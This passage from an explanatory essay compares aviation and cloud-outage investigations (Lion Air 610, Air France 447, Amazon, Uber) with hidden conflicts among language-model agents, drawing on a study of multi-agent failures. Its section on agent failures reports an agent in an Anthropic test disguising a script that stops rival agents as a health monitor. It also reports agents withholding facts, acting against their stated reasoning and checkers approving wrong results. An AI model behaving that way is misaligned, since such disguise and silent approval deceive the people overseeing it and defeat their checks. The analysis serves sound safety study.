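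The best opportunity for review was therefore while the aircraft was on the ground. Mechanics could have tested the sensor then, whereas the pilots of flight 610 also had to fly the aircraft, which crashed 13 minutes after take-off. The committee also identifies two earlier chances to find the fault, when a repair company tested the sensor and when mechanics installed it.

In the air, pilots would have learned from the alert that the sensors disagreed, but not that MCAS was acting on one of them. Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. A reviewer who learns of a conflict also needs to know which automated actions depend on the disputed information. Software can't determine which of two sensors is wrong just by comparing them, but it can stop acting on either until someone finds out.

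### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. In this accident, the automation detected a conflict and handed control to the pilots at once. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, describes how the Airbus A330's flight control computers handle its three measurements of airspeed:

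- They normally use the middle value.
- If one value differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of those two.
- If the remaining two then differ too much, they reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections.
- They also switch to this mode if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

The last rule guards against errors shared by all three speed probes, which ice crystals can block in the same way. An aircraft doesn't normally lose 30 knots in a second, so a drop that sudden is suspicious even if all three measurements agree.

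At 2:10:05, the measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because of ice. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling, which happens when the angle of attack is too high for the wings to produce enough lift. The captain was out of the cockpit, and one of the two co-pilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. By the time the captain returned about a minute and a half later, it had stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speeds first conflicted.

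The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of reliable speed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall. The aircraft's design could have helped them more. It did not display the angle of attack directly, and the marker for the stall warning speed disappears when the computers reject the speed measurements.

The stall warning could also mislead pilots. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning to prevent false alarms. The warning can therefore stop in a deep stall, when the danger is greatest. If the pilots then correctly lower the nose, the speed rises and the warning can start again. Like Boeing's supplier, the designers had a good reason to ignore invalid data, but under their rule silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the system had rejected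 the readings.

After the handover, the co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while working out what was wrong with the instruments. The diagnosis could have waited, because ice blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two, and keeping the aircraft's attitude and engine thrust steady would probably have kept it safe for that long. When a person takes over a conflict at short notice, the system should therefore hold the situation as steady as it can, and show them what to do first and what is still uncertain.

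More training might also have helped, since a reviewer who rarely sees a type of conflict will be slow to recognise it. Several of the BEA's 41 recommendations concerned pilots' training and flight simulators. An insurer could similarly have reviewers practise on old cases, including some in which the usual sources of information fail.

### How much time there was

No single escalation rule could have worked in all these cases, because the time between a detectable conflict and the harm ranged from almost none to more than one flight.

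| Conflict | Time available | What could have acted in time |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address plans | Almost none | A check when writing the plan |
| Amazon's health checks | Hours | Engineers, or a limit on removals |
| Uber's classifications | Up to 5.6 seconds | Automatic braking or an attentive operator |
| Lion Air's sensors | At least one earlier flight | Mechanics on the ground |
| Air France's airspeeds | About a minute before the stall | Pilots who kept the aircraft steady |

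A person who first has to learn what the conflict is about needs minutes at least. If harm can come sooner, people have to decide in advance what the system should do when a conflict occurs. They can also review the conflict afterwards, as mechanics can between flights, to stop it from happening again.

### Failures among language-model agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Stoica and colleagues, is the closest equivalent to these investigations for language-model agents. Its records come from seven multi-agent systems working mainly on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Human experts developed the failure categories, and a language model applied them to most of the records.

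System design problems, such as agents that repeat steps or fail to stop when they should, made up more than two fifths of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounted for about a third, and faulty or missing verification for a little over a fifth.

Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, both in the second group, together made up less than 3% of all failures. In one example, an agent that managed a phone's apps learned that a username had to be a phone number, but did not tell the supervising agent. The supervisor kept trying to log in with the wrong username, neither agent asked a question that would have exposed the conflict, and the task failed.

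The low figure does not show that hidden conflicts are rare. Withheld information is hard to spot, since an annotator has to notice both that one agent had a fact and that another needed it. Some failures in other categories also hide conflicts. In about 13–14% of failures, an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, and another agent that saw only the action would not know this. When a checker skips its work or approves a wrong result, it never raises the objection that should have alerted a reviewer. The percentages are shares of the failures found, not of all runs, so they don't measure how often a workflow will fail. The newest models may fail in different ways.

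Few public reports describe real accidents in which a conflict between language-model agents stayed hidden. The clearest examples come from experiments and software projects, such as Carlini's agents that overwrote each other's fixes, or the Anthropic test in which an agent disguised a script for stopping its rivals as a health monitor. The shortage of reports is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare. A plane crash leads to an official investigation, but a company that finds a wrongly refused claim can correct it privately. If its workflow discarded an agent's objection, the company may not know there was a conflict to report.

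### Where the comparison with older automation fails

The Amazon outage applies most directly to language-model agents. They read and write shared files and databases as other programs do, so an outdated check by an agent can cause the same damage as one by a fixed program. The lessons about filters and handovers also apply, because they concern the design around the components more than the components themselves.

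Sensor conflicts resemble disagreements between agents less closely. Two angle-of-attack sensors measure nearly the same physical quantity in the same unit, so engineers can define a conflict as a difference of 10 degrees for 10 seconds. There is no such scale for the difference between "the pipe burst" and "the pipe had been leaking". Engineers also know many of the ways a sensor can fail and can guard against some of them, for example by heating a speed probe to keep out ice. An agent's errors depend on the wording of its instructions and the contents of each file, so nobody can list them in advance.

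Unlike the left and right sensors, agents can also influence each other, and one may give up a correct answer after reading its peers' answers. An agent can also get around another agent in ways its designers did not foresee. Amazon's Enactors, by contrast, followed fixed code, and their conflict stayed hidden only because nobody had written a check for it.

Other differences make agents' conflicts easier to review. Unlike a sensor, an agent can cite a line in an invoice, and a reviewer can check that line even if the agent's explanation is a rationalisation. Many decisions that companies give to agents can also wait. A disputed insurance claim can usually sit in a queue for a day, while the Uber car had seconds. But agents that manage computer systems can do damage as quickly as Amazon's Enactors did.

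Investigators can reconstruct the older accidents in unusual detail. The Air France flight recorder stored about 1,300 measurements and survived nearly two years on the ocean floor. Volvo and Uber could replay the Tempe crash in simulations with different software. A company can keep equally complete records of what its agents read and wrote, but replaying a case may give a different result each time. The company would therefore have to run the same case many times to learn whether a conflict was a fluke.

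Accident reports also leave out the conflicts that automation resolved safely. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the NTSB's report does not include how often the software changed an object's classification on those trips without harm. The accidents show how a hidden or badly handled conflict can cause harm, but a company can't use them to estimate what share of its own conflicts will.
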